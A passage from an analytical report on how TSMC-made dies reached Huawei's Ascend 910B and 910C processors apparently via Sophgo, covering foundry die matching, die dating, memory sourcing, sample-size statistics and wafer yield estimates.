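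The exact date of the notice to Washington is less certain. On 22 October, the source in The Japan Times said it had come a couple of weeks earlier, which is consistent with 11 October but doesn't confirm the day. An update to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* says TSMC notified the US government only after TechInsights published. That may be right by a day or two, but it omits the private warning that prompted the notice.

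Some early reports gave a different reason for the notice. SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a newspaper account in which TSMC told officials that it had received an order for a processor resembling the 910B. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that TSMC had uncovered an order through a proxy and refused it, which would mean it caught the scheme before making any chips. But in its 2024 annual report, quoted by TechSoda, TSMC says it warned the authorities that a type of chip it had already made for a customer "might have been diverted". TSMC may also have received a suspicious new order.

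On 18 October, the technology news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether TSMC had been supplying Huawei. BIS officials had met TSMC executives in mid-October, and one person told Bloomberg that the TechInsights report did not come up. That account is hard to reconcile with a notice sent a few days before, unless different officials handled the two matters.

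Bloomberg and Reuters published the teardown finding on 22 October, and Reuters reported the halt in shipments the next day. The customer was not publicly identified for a few days, and other companies came under suspicion. Li notes in *Unveiling Sophgo* that the chip design company Alchip had to deny any involvement with Huawei. On 26 October, The Information and Reuters both named Sophgo. Sophgo denied any relationship with Huawei on the 27th, and Bitmain issued its own denial on the 28th.

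### How a foundry matches a die to an order

TSMC apparently needed only a few days to get from TechInsights' warning to a customer. It has not explained how, but a foundry holds everything it needs for such a search. A customer sends its finished design as a set of drawings, one for each layer, that fix the position of every shape on the die. The foundry checks the drawings against its rules, fills empty areas with dummy metal and has masks made. It keeps the files and links each set of masks to a product number, a customer account and the wafers it makes with them. Given a good image of an unknown die, its engineers can work backwards:

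1. They list the products on the right process whose dies have the right outline.
2. They overlay the stored drawing of one layer on the image of the same layer.
3. When a drawing fits, they look up which customer supplied it.
4. They pull the production and shipping records for every batch made with those masks.

Few customers order a die as large as the 910B's, so size alone would eliminate most candidates. A standard lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 × 33 mm at once. If Kurnal's dimensions are right, the die fills more than three quarters of that area, so each exposure prints only one.

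An overlay can then be close to conclusive. Suppose the engineers compare the positions of 50 wire ends, and an unrelated layout has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each one. If the matches are independent, the chance that all 50 occur by accident is 1 in 10⁵⁰. They are not independent inside a block that two customers have licensed from the same supplier, so the engineers need to compare circuits that the customer designed itself, or the arrangement of the whole die.

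An outside laboratory can image the die but has no drawings to compare the image with, because customers' layouts are among the files a foundry guards most closely. It could compare the die with a chip bought from Sophgo, but only if Sophgo had sold the same chip openly. Even a perfect match would only show that the two chips shared a design. The laboratory would still lack the purchase order, the billing account and the delivery address.

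Investigators who study recovered weapons divide the work in a similar way. Researchers at organisations such as Conflict Armament Research photograph the electronics in a captured drone or missile, record the part numbers and lot codes, and ask the manufacturer who bought that lot. They then ask each buyer in turn who bought it next, until one doesn't answer. Most of those components are catalogue parts with many customers, so a lot code may lead to several distributors. A custom die should lead to only one customer, which makes the first step of the trace much less ambiguous. However, a drone's components usually still have their original packages and markings, while the 910B die was in a package made for Huawei, without any label or paperwork from its first sale.

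### Five premises and their evidence

The claim that Huawei obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo combines five premises:

| Premise | Main public evidence | Who holds the decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC made the die | TechInsights' analysis and TSMC's reaction to it | Any laboratory with a sample and a good reference library |
| Huawei designed it | Its use in a Huawei product and its resemblance to earlier Huawei chips | Huawei, or a laboratory with both generations |
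| It was not pre-2020 stock | The change of process and the reported match with Sophgo's order | TSMC |
| It matched a Sophgo order | Unnamed sources describing TSMC's records | TSMC and US investigators |
| Sophgo's dies reached Huawei | The die in the card, combined with the match | Whoever has the shipping records |

TechInsights' laboratory established that TSMC made the die. Gate pitch alone would barely have distinguished it from an SMIC die, because the gate pitches of TSMC's fast version of N7 and SMIC's N+2 differ by only about 1 nm. With the 1.5 nm measurement error used in the earlier examples, a reading of 64 nm favours TSMC by only e^(1/4.5), or 1.25 to 1. Row height separates the two processes much better, but TechInsights published neither measurement.

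TSMC's behaviour makes up for much of that secrecy. It cut off a customer, alerted two governments and wrote in its annual report that it had manufactured the chip in question. If SMIC had made the die by copying TSMC's process, TSMC would have had no matching design in its files and every reason to say so. A SMIC copy, one of the three explanations heise online had listed, is therefore very unlikely.

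Public evidence is slightly less clear on whether Huawei designed the die. Sophgo designs AI processors, so Huawei could in theory have bought one and put it in a card. That would have been a strange choice, because Huawei would have had to adapt its AI software to another company's cores. The cores in Kurnal's photographs have also been identified as a new version of DaVinci, Huawei's own AI core, which counts against a Sophgo design. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024) cites The Information's report that TSMC and the Commerce Department had found Sophgo's chips similar in design to Huawei's AI chips. The August 2020 rule applied whoever had designed the die, so the designer's identity matters mainly for what TSMC could have recognised when it took the order.

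Old stock was a serious possibility. Huawei had bought heavily before the 2020 deadline, and in late 2023 it released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. If heise online is right about the process, the die in the 910B was not a leftover Ascend 910 die, because those used N7+. But TSMC had been mass-producing N7 since 2018, and Bloomberg noted that it was unclear whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the deadline.

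The match with Sophgo greatly weakens the stockpile explanation, since TSMC's records would list any chips Huawei ordered for itself under Huawei's name. The explanation is still possible. Taiwan's economic ministry said the unnamed client had dealt with TSMC since before the 2020 deadline, so that client's order could also have been old. The order dates would settle the matter, but TSMC has not published them. *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025) reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the production of dies matching Sophgo's design "in recent years".

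The link to Sophgo's order rests on anonymous sources. Freifeld and Potkin cite two in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, and The Information also cited two. Reuters repeated the match in December 2024 and April 2025, again citing anonymous sources. These reports may all go back to one search of TSMC's files and a handful of people who knew the result, so they may not be independent evidence. They also differ in strength. Reuters' sources said that the die "matched" one Sophgo had ordered, which suggests the same design, while The Information's sources said the designs were similar.

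Other evidence supports the identification. TSMC did cut off a customer, and TheEnergyMag points out that Sophgo did not deny being that customer. The timing of the relationship also fits. Asia Times says Sophgo was founded in April 2019, while Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, says 2020, and either date could fall before the September deadline. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) restricted 16 companies, including Xiamen Sophgo Technologies, partly because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". If the anonymous sources had named the wrong company, it seems unlikely that the US government would have repeated their mistake with full access to TSMC's cooperation.

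If TSMC made this design only for Sophgo, and the die turned up in a Huawei card, then at least one of Sophgo's dies reached Huawei. Nobody has shown publicly how it got there or who knew. Freifeld and Potkin report that Reuters could not determine the route. TSMC said only that the chip "might have been" diverted, and it mentioned business partners and third parties as possible culprits in such cases. BIS cited a risk of diversion, which is a reason to restrict a company in future but not a finding that it delivered anything.

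TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relays the most detailed account of the route, from unnamed industry sources. They say a third party orders the chips and has them shipped to China, where other firms separate them and package them as AI processors. TechInsights' analysts suspected that the packaging they examined was Chinese work, which is consistent with this account but equally consistent with Huawei having stockpiled bare dies and packaged them in China later. TrendForce also credits Reuters with reporting that Huawei had placed its orders through Sophgo, which is a stronger claim than Freifeld and Potkin made.

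By April 2025, the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo but had taken no public action against TSMC, according to Freifeld. Such a case usually starts with a proposed charging letter that gives the dates and value of the alleged violations, which could supply the missing order dates. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion, but Freifeld's sources described only a possible penalty.

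### What the companies denied

Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC after the implementation of the amendments" to the US rules in 2020. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Both statements could be true even if Huawei's processors contained recent TSMC dies. If Sophgo placed the order, Huawei had no account with TSMC and received nothing from it directly. Huawei's statement would also be consistent with a die that TSMC had made before the rules took effect.

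Sophgo issued a broader denial, saying it had no "direct or indirect business relationship" with Huawei, past or present. The word "indirect" appears to rule out a knowing sale through a middleman. Sophgo also said it had complied with all applicable export laws, that the US investigation had nothing to do with it or its product, and that it had given TSMC a "detailed investigation report" to prove this.

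Sophgo's denial deserves some weight because it was public and detailed, and a false statement could have worsened the company's position with TSMC and the US government. Its affiliate Bitmain also had a lot to lose, since it depends on TSMC's advanced processes for its mining chips. For this reason, heise online thought any involvement with Huawei would be surprising.

But in the statement as Asia Times quotes it, Sophgo did not say whether it had ordered a die of this design or who had bought the finished dies. If it had sold them to a distributor without asking where they were going, it might honestly believe that it had no relationship with Huawei. The investigation report might answer these questions, but it went to TSMC and was not made public. TSMC kept the suspension in place after the statement, and the US government restricted Sophgo less than three months later, so neither seems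 to have found the report convincing. That is only indirect evidence of what the report contained, since both also had reasons to be cautious.

Asia Times reported several older connections between Huawei and people or companies linked to Sophgo. Micree Zhan, who co-founded both Sophgo and Bitmain, had tried to run Bitmain using Huawei's management methods. A former Huawei employee was Sophgo's legal representative until 2021. In 2018, a Bitmain unit worked with Huawei on bitcoin wallets for Huawei phones. These connections are weak evidence because Huawei is one of China's largest technology employers, and many Chinese chip companies could list similar ones.

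### Could an intermediary have deceived TSMC?

Before anyone had named Sophgo, some commentators thought Huawei could not have used an intermediary to order the chips from TSMC. Tom's Hardware argued that the Ascend 910 was too complex for Huawei to "sneak" its design into TSMC this way. heise online argued that no front company could order a chip without TSMC realising what it was making, and that TSMC would recognise a relative of the Ascend 910 unless the 910B was an extensive new development.

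TSMC could have seen that it was making a large AI processor, because a die of more than 600 mm² with many identical cores and several wide memory connections has few other uses. Heim said that because the design was for AI, TSMC should not have made it for a company based in China, given the risk that the chips would end up with Huawei.

TSMC would have found it much harder to recognise the design as Huawei's. The 910B die in Kurnal's photographs has a different outline from the 910, fewer cores and a new core design, and the move from N7+ to N7HPC would have forced Huawei to redo the layout anyway. These changes come close to the extensive new development that heise online had considered possible. TSMC's automatic checks test whether a layout obeys the manufacturing rules and don't identify who drew it. An engineer would have had to compare the new files with a former customer's to notice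 the resemblance, and a foundry has good reason to discourage such comparisons because its customers compete with each other.

Sophgo was also a believable customer for such a chip. The Standard reports that state-run universities in China had bought AI chips from Sophgo and Bitmain to build AI tools, and that police stations had bought them for surveillance. The intermediary needed to pass off only the computing die to TSMC as its own, because the memory, the interposer and the final assembly could all come from elsewhere.

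The foundry's dependence on what its customers tell it later became a regulatory issue. In November 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that a US rule no longer lets foundries assume a design's performance from the customer's specifications. The rule suggests that foundries had not always worked out for themselves what each chip could do.

The argument from complexity is therefore not a good reason to doubt the Sophgo link, but it is a reason to ask what TSMC knew. TSMC found the match within days once it had a die to look for, so it had the means to check. Whether anyone had a reason to check earlier depends on the order documents and on what Sophgo told TSMC about the end user. Some early reports suggested that TSMC spotted a suspicious order resembling the 910B without help. If so, its staff could recognise Huawei's work at the ordering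 stage, and the failure to stop the earlier order would need more explanation.

### What remains unpublished

TechInsights declined to comment when the story broke, and the full report has never been public. In August 2025, it confirmed in a short notice that it had completed package and die analyses of the 910B in 2024, but it did not repeat its findings.

Outsiders therefore can't check the pitches and row heights, or find out whether the reference library included an N7HPC chip of known origin. It is also unclear how many processors TechInsights opened, though Bloomberg's sources said "at least one". If it was only one, the finding proves that a TSMC die got into a Huawei card but is weak evidence about the rest of the production run. TechInsights also hasn't published the marks on the die or explained how it identified a processor that Huawei says it never launched.

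Later findings provide some of the missing evidence. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C. In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die "analyzed by this organization in October 2024", which suggests that it did not dispute the original attribution. SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both the 910B and the 910C, and that every one contained TSMC dies. It did not say how many chips they had examined.

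Tom's Hardware still disagrees in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, reporting that SMIC makes the 910B on N+1 and that the die TechInsights found was the original Ascend 910 design, which TSMC had unwittingly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Both sides agree that TSMC made a die for Huawei after the cut-off, but not on which one. heise online's report of N7HPC counts against the Tom's Hardware account, because the original design used N7+. The samples SemiAnalysis describes also count against it, although SemiAnalysis's claim that TSMC made "the vast majority" of 910B and 910C processors is consistent with SMIC having made some of the dies.

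A scaled photograph of the die TechInsights opened would show which design it was. The original Ascend 910 has 32 cores on 456 mm², and the die that Kurnal labelled 910B has 25 cores on 666 mm². Publishing the photograph would not reveal who sold TechInsights the card.

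## Dating a die and finding parts from several sources

TSMC's order records would show when it made the dies in the Ascend 910B, but those records are private. Outsiders have to estimate a die's age from indirect evidence, most of which gives the date of some other event, such as when the chip was packaged. Evidence from one part applies only to that part, because the processor and memory in a package may come from different companies and different years.

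### From tape-out to sale

At tape-out, the designer sends the chip's final layout to the foundry. The foundry has masks made and starts the first wafers, which spend months in the fab on an advanced process. The dies then go to a packaging firm, either at once or after a long wait in a die bank. The finished package goes onto a board, and the product goes on sale.

A foundry can use the same masks for years, so two identical dies may differ in age by as much as the production run lasted. Each kind of evidence therefore sets only one limit on when the foundry made a particular die:

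| Evidence | What it dates | Limit on the die's age |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | The end of the design work | Earliest date |
| Mask revision code | The change to that mask | Earliest date |
| Start of production on the process | The first commercial wafers | Earliest date, except for trial wafers |
| Date code on the package | Packaging | Latest date |
| Purchase record | Sale | Latest date |
| The foundry's order to stop production | The last wafers | Latest date, if the foundry's account is correct |

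Mask revision codes can help date a die. Suppose a designer tapes out a chip in March 2021, finds a fault and fixes it by moving a few wires in the M3 layer. In January 2022, the foundry replaces the M3 mask, and the code printed on that layer changes from A to B. A die with the B code must date from January 2022 or later. A die with the A code is probably older, but the foundry could have used the old mask again. The date of the new mask is usually in private records, and without it an analyst can tell only which version came first.

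The memory in Huawei's Mate 80 phones illustrates each limit. Ahmad and Wagner identified Samsung dies from a generation called 1a, which they note has shipped in volume only since 2022, so Huawei can't have bought them before the September 2020 cut-off. The CXMT package has a date code for week 45 of 2025, which began on 3 November. CXMT must have made the dies inside before the end of that week, and Huawei can't have assembled the phone before the week began.

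### The Kirin 9006C

An earliest and a latest date are most useful when they are close together, as they were for the Kirin 9006C, the processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop. Huawei released the laptop in late 2023, a few months after the SMIC-made Kirin 9000S had surprised observers. The 9006C was a 5 nm chip, and industry experts speculated that SMIC had reached 5 nm, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg had TechInsights take the laptop apart, and the result came out in January 2024.

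TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributes the laptop's chip to TSMC "with high confidence". The die had the same process node and metal stack as the Kirin 9000, a phone processor TSMC made for Huawei in 2020. The package was also similar, and the chip was packaged in week 35 of 2020.

Upper wiring is a poor guide to the foundry because designers choose how many thick upper layers to use. Two unrelated chips on TSMC's 5 nm process would share their finest pitches but could easily differ in their upper layers. The matching metal stack therefore suggests that the 9006C is closely related to the Kirin 9000, which Huawei had designed before the cut-off. TechInsights did not say that the two dies were identical.

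TSMC almost certainly made the die in the first eight months of 2020, because its 5 nm process entered volume production only that year and week 35 ended on 30 August. To be lawful, production for Huawei had to start before 15 May, just over 15 weeks before the end of week 35. Making the wafers and packaging the dies probably took longer than that for a 5 nm chip, in which case production started in time.

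The Taipei Times gives the packaging date only as "late 2020", which could fall on either side of the September deadline. TechInsights' more precise date places the chip before the deadline.

A false date code could undermine this reasoning, since anyone hiding that TSMC made the chip later would want an old date on the package. But TSMC would then have had to make 5 nm chips closely related to a known Huawei processor, either in secret or without noticing the resemblance. Old stock is a much simpler explanation, because Huawei had bought heavily before the deadline, including the Kirin 9000.

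The mistaken rumour about the Kirin 9000S had relied on the same week, read from the number "2035". The dimensions of the 9000S contradicted that reading, while those of the 9006C were consistent with its date code.

### The Ascend 910C

The age of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C is less certain. The chip combines two 910B dies in one package and began shipping in volume in 2025. On 3 October of that year, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. According to the full article, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, one sample contained Samsung memory and another contained SK Hynix memory.

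TSMC replied that the 910C appeared to contain the same die that TechInsights had studied the previous October, and that the die was neither newer nor more advanced. It added, "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then."

A laboratory can check part of this reply. If the dies in the 910C have the same layout, pitches and mask codes as the 910B die from 2024, they share its design and process. A newer mask code would suggest later production. But matching codes would not prove that TSMC made the dies before October 2024, because a die made a year later with the same masks would look the same. Outsiders depend on TSMC for the production date, and TSMC has a strong interest in showing that it stopped.

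The physical evidence alone allows any production date from April 2018, when TSMC began mass-producing N7, to August 2025, by which time TechInsights had finished its first analyses of the 910C. TSMC's statement moves the latest date back to October 2024, which agrees with the halt in shipments that the Taipei Times (2024) reported. That range still includes dates before and after the 2020 deadline, so dates alone can't show whether the 910C contains lawful old stock or recent production, although they can for the Kirin 9006C.

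Other evidence favours recent production. TSMC halted manufacturing in 2024, which suggests that it had not finished the last wafer in 2020. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a CSIS study, placed Huawei's acquisition of the dies in 2024. Neither account gives a date for the dies that TechInsights opened.

### Two mistaken dates

Some accounts of the 910C mistook the date of the 2024 analysis for the date of manufacture. In *TechInsights Teardown*, a SemiWiki forum discussion opened by KevinK, one summary claims that TSMC manufactured the dies "in October 2024". The same summary contradicts this by placing their manufacture before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Another participant then used the October date to suggest that TSMC had deliberately ignored who the real customer was.

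TechInsights reported on the 910B in October 2024, but TSMC must have made the die well before then. By 22 October, when Bloomberg published the finding, TechInsights had already bought a card and ground down its processor. Before that, someone had to package the die, mount it on the card and sell the card, which all takes time. Such cards had been on sale since 2022.

GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* makes the opposite mistake by claiming that TSMC traced the components to wafers made before September 2020. TSMC gave no manufacturing date in the reply that Bloomberg quoted. It said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

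The confusion probably arose because TSMC stopped shipments twice. It stopped supplying Huawei directly in September 2020, and it stopped making this die in October 2024 after learning where some of the dies had gone. A report that the dies date from "before TSMC stopped shipments" could refer to either event. A die made for Huawei before the first halt could be lawful stock, but one made between the two halts would have needed a licence if TSMC knew it was for Huawei.

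### Identifying and dating the memory

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of thin memory dies on top of a base die, joined by metal columns that run through the silicon. A laboratory can look for the maker's name on the dies and compare the memory cells and the arrangement of the columns with known examples. The material between the dies can also help identify the maker, since SK Hynix fills the gaps in its HBM2E with a liquid compound that hardens, while Samsung puts a film between the dies before pressing them together. TechInsights has not said publicly which features it used for the 910C.

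The memory's generation sets an earliest date. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM2E in July 2020, and it told Bloomberg it had "ceased all transactions with Huawei" after that year's restrictions. If both statements are right, it could have sold HBM2E to Huawei for only about ten weeks before the September deadline. The stacks in the 910C could come from that period, or Huawei could have obtained them later from someone else. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear when and how Huawei had acquired the memory from SK Hynix or Samsung. Samsung said it complied with US rules and had no business relationships with restricted entities.

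A later indirect purchase would have been easier for memory than for a custom processor. HBM is a standard product that many companies can buy, and the United States did not restrict its sale to China as a whole until December 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers that passed it on to Huawei. It also reports that after the controls began, companies such as CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, Huawei was reportedly removing memory from products made for that purpose.

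Such a stack would have been packaged twice, first in its original chip and then in the Huawei processor. A date code on the Huawei package would record only the second date. A laboratory might find old solder or damaged connections on a reused stack, but neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis has published such evidence for the 910C. Without it, the teardown supports the claim that Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory, but doesn't establish how Huawei got it.

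### Why one attribution is not enough

Patel and colleagues' figures imply that a 910C carries eight memory stacks as well as its two computing dies. A statement such as "TSMC made the 910C" is therefore too broad, because it describes only the computing dies and not the memory, the interposer or the company that assembled the package. A careful report lists the maker, process and date range for each part, and states which sample each finding came from.

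The country of assembly does not reliably show where the silicon was made. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* compares two versions of a Huawei server processor launched in 2019. They were packaged in different countries using different technologies, but contained the same silicon. An analyst who used the country named on the package to identify the silicon's origin would have assigned identical dies to two places.

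Samples of the same product can also have the same processor but different memory. This is true of the 910C and the Mate 80 Pro Max; SemiAnalysis found CXMT memory in some of the phones and Samsung memory in others. Manufacturers often buy interchangeable memory from several suppliers to keep production going if one runs short, so mixed memory alone is not a sign of smuggling.

Opening more units makes a laboratory more likely to find every supplier, but a small sample can easily miss one. If two suppliers each provide the memory for half of all units, two randomly chosen units will include memory from both only half the time. If the second supplier provides the memory for 10 per cent of units, ten random units will miss it entirely about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real samples may do worse, because units bought together from one dealer may come from the same production batch.

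Whole systems can also contain parts from several sources. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5 nm process, and that shell companies have ordered network switch chips from TSMC for Huawei's large AI systems. They include Kurnal's die photograph of the Kunpeng 930 but no process measurements. If they are right, a Huawei server could contain an SMIC-made AI processor and a TSMC-made host processor, and a teardown of one would not show which foundry made the other.

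### The missing SMIC-made Ascend dies

SMIC may well have made some 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues include dies from both SMIC and TSMC in their estimate of Huawei's output, and they say that SMIC struggled at first while Huawei relied on its stock of TSMC dies. But this is a market estimate, and every physical sample that SemiAnalysis knew of by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

These findings are compatible if most of the samples were made while Huawei was using up the TSMC stock. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about June 2026. A 910C with a date code from the second half of 2026 would therefore be more likely to contain an SMIC die than one from early 2025.

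An SMIC version should be fairly easy to recognise. SMIC's design rules differ from TSMC's, so Huawei would have had to redo the layout, and the two dies would probably differ in size or block positions. The cell rows should also differ in height if SMIC used N+2 and the TSMC die has the 300 nm rows of the faster N7 library. A laboratory should check both computing dies in a 910C, because finding that TSMC made one doesn't establish who made the other.

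No laboratory appears to have published a cross-section of an SMIC-made Ascend die, and the die photograph that Tom's Hardware labelled as an SMIC-made 910B is no substitute for one.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series is even less well documented. Huawei did not disclose the foundry, the packaging technology or how it made the memory when it announced the series, according to Tom's Hardware. No die teardown of the series appears to have been public by early December 2026.

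The best independent study so far, Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), used software to test an Ascend 950PR with 28 matrix-arithmetic cores and 128 GiB of memory. In one test, each core in turn followed a chain of memory addresses, each giving the location of the next. The core had to finish one read before starting another, so the team could time each read. Cores on the same die should take similar times to reach the same addresses. When the team compared the timings of every pair of cores, the cores fell into two groups, which matched two dies.

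This method leaves the chip intact and can show how its parts connect, but memory timings do not identify a foundry. The study also shows that the exact version of a sample matters, because Huawei sorts computing dies and memory by quality and sells several versions of the 950PR with different core counts, cache sizes and memory. Recording a sample only as "Ascend 950PR" would not distinguish them.

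Epoch AI reports that the 950PR shares its computing die with the 950DT, which was due in the last quarter of 2026. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 144 GB and 4 terabytes per second. If the computing die is the same design, a laboratory that identifies its process in one model will have good evidence about the other. It would still have to examine the memory separately.

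The memory in Huawei's 950 series may be harder to attribute than Samsung's or SK Hynix's. Huawei calls the memory its own but has not said who makes the silicon, so Huawei's name on a memory die would not identify the manufacturer, just as it does not on a processor.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that SMIC's N+3 process is too new, and too limited by its older lithography, to produce large AI dies with a good yield. This is a forecast based on the Kirin 9030, a phone chip, and not a finding about the 950. SMIC could still have made the computing die, as many observers would expect, either on N+2 or on N+3 with a low yield. Huawei could also have gone to another foundry.

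The 950's computing die is a new design, so it cannot be a leftover 910B die from TSMC. If a laboratory found a TSMC die in a 950PR, it would next need to establish when that die was taped out. A tape-out after September 2020 would rule out old stock and point to a separate order.

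## What teardowns can say about quantities

A teardown that finds a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B proves that TSMC made at least one such die. Identifying both computing dies in a 910C as TSMC's proves that it made at least two. Published estimates of how many reached Huawei go as high as about three million. To estimate the total, analysts have to rely mainly on people who have seen orders or shipments, or who say they have. Laboratories can help by opening enough chips to put an upper limit on the share that another foundry could have made, and by measuring the dies to work out how many fit on a wafer.

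### How far a run of matching samples goes

Suppose a laboratory picks n chips at random from all those Huawei has sold and finds a TSMC die in every one. Some of the unopened chips may still contain SMIC dies. If their share is p, the chance of missing them n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

**Upper limit on the share from elsewhere = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

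| Samples, all from one foundry | Upper limit on the share from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If all ten dies examined are from TSMC, the upper limit on SMIC's share is 26 per cent, but this is not an estimate of the share. The result would be certain if SMIC made none of the dies, and would still happen about one time in five if it made 15 per cent. If one of the ten were from SMIC, the upper limit would rise to 39 per cent.

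Bloomberg reported "multiple samples" of the 910C without saying how many. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article, that TSMC made the dies in the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips, but they gave no sample size either. If every chip in a random sample had TSMC dies, five chips would be enough to show with 95% confidence that TSMC made more than half, but showing that it made more than nine tenths would take 29. Patel and his coauthors may have had other grounds for the claim, such as information about Huawei's supplies.

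The formula also assumes that each sample was an independent draw, which is unlikely for cards that a laboratory buys through dealers. A factory tends to work through one delivery of wafers before starting the next, so five cards from the same production batch may all contain dies from the same foundry. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

**Effective samples = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

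Here m is the number of samples from each batch, and r measures how alike the members of a batch are, from 0 (no more alike than any other chips) to 1 (identical). If r is 1, ten cards in two batches of five count as only two samples, and the upper limit rises from 26 per cent to 78 per cent. If r is 0.5, they count as 3.3 samples and the limit is 59 per cent. For the same reason, the two dies in a 910C should normally count as one sample. Nobody has published a value of r for Ascend cards.

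A random sample is also hard to get. A laboratory outside China can buy only the cards that leave the country, and the samples that existed in April 2025 could not include anything Huawei made later. Dies still in a die bank are not in any product, so a laboratory cannot sample them by buying products.

Even an exact share would not give a total. If TSMC made 75 per cent of the dies, it could have made 75,000 out of 100,000 or 1.5 million out of 2 million. An analyst also needs a count of either the TSMC dies or the others. For example, the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that this may cover only chips made entirely within China. If it does, and if a random sample had shown TSMC dies in 75 per cent of that year's chips, then another 600,000 chips would contain TSMC dies. If the true share were 85 per cent, the number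 would be 1.13 million, so an error of ten percentage points in the share would nearly double the result.

### From die area to wafers

The area of a die is much easier to establish than its share of production. The 910B die that Kurnal photographed measures 21.32 × 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm², according to Tom's Hardware. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 106 such dies if nothing went to waste. But rectangles do not fill a circle, and the incomplete dies around the edge are useless. A common approximation subtracts them:

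**Gross dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

With a wafer diameter d of 300 mm and a die area A of 665.61 mm², this gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies per wafer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* uses the same area and also gets roughly 80.

Drawing the dies as rectangles on the wafer and counting them gives a similar answer. The grid can be centred in four symmetrical ways, because in each direction the wafer's centre can fall either in the middle of a die or on the boundary between two. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, three of these arrangements fit 80 dies and one fits 85. An error in the measured area matters little, since a die 3 per cent larger would reduce the approximate count by about three.

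No published cross-section shows which foundry made this die. If SMIC made it, the TSMC version of the 910B might have a slightly different area.

The gross count can be used to check claims about production volume. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers yield at most 1.6 million working dies. The claim would be reasonable for a year's output, so "per month" may be a mistake.

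Yield is much less certain than area. The table shows how many wafers a foundry would need to make two quantities of working dies, assuming 80 gross dies per wafer:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers for 2 million | Wafers for 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 125,000 | 181,000 |
| 40% | 32 | 62,500 | 91,000 |
| 60% | 48 | 42,000 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 64 | 31,000 | 45,000 |

The same uncertainty applies when estimating the number of dies from the number of wafers. If a leaked invoice showed that Sophgo had bought 60,000 wafers, they could have yielded between 960,000 and 3.84 million working dies.

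### What is known about the yield

A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on an SMIC wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20 per cent. The Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40 per cent in February 2025. CSIS's industry sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with degraded performance.

The size of the die is one reason for such a low yield. If defects fall at random, the proportion of dies without any is

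**Yield = e^(−D × A)**

where D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². If 70 per cent of those dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies working. For the 910B's 665.61 mm², the formula gives 18 per cent, close to CSIS's figure.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on the yield assumed for SMIC's phone processors, which CSIS puts anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, the formula predicts a yield of only 3 per cent for the 910B. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies free of defects than the formula predicts.

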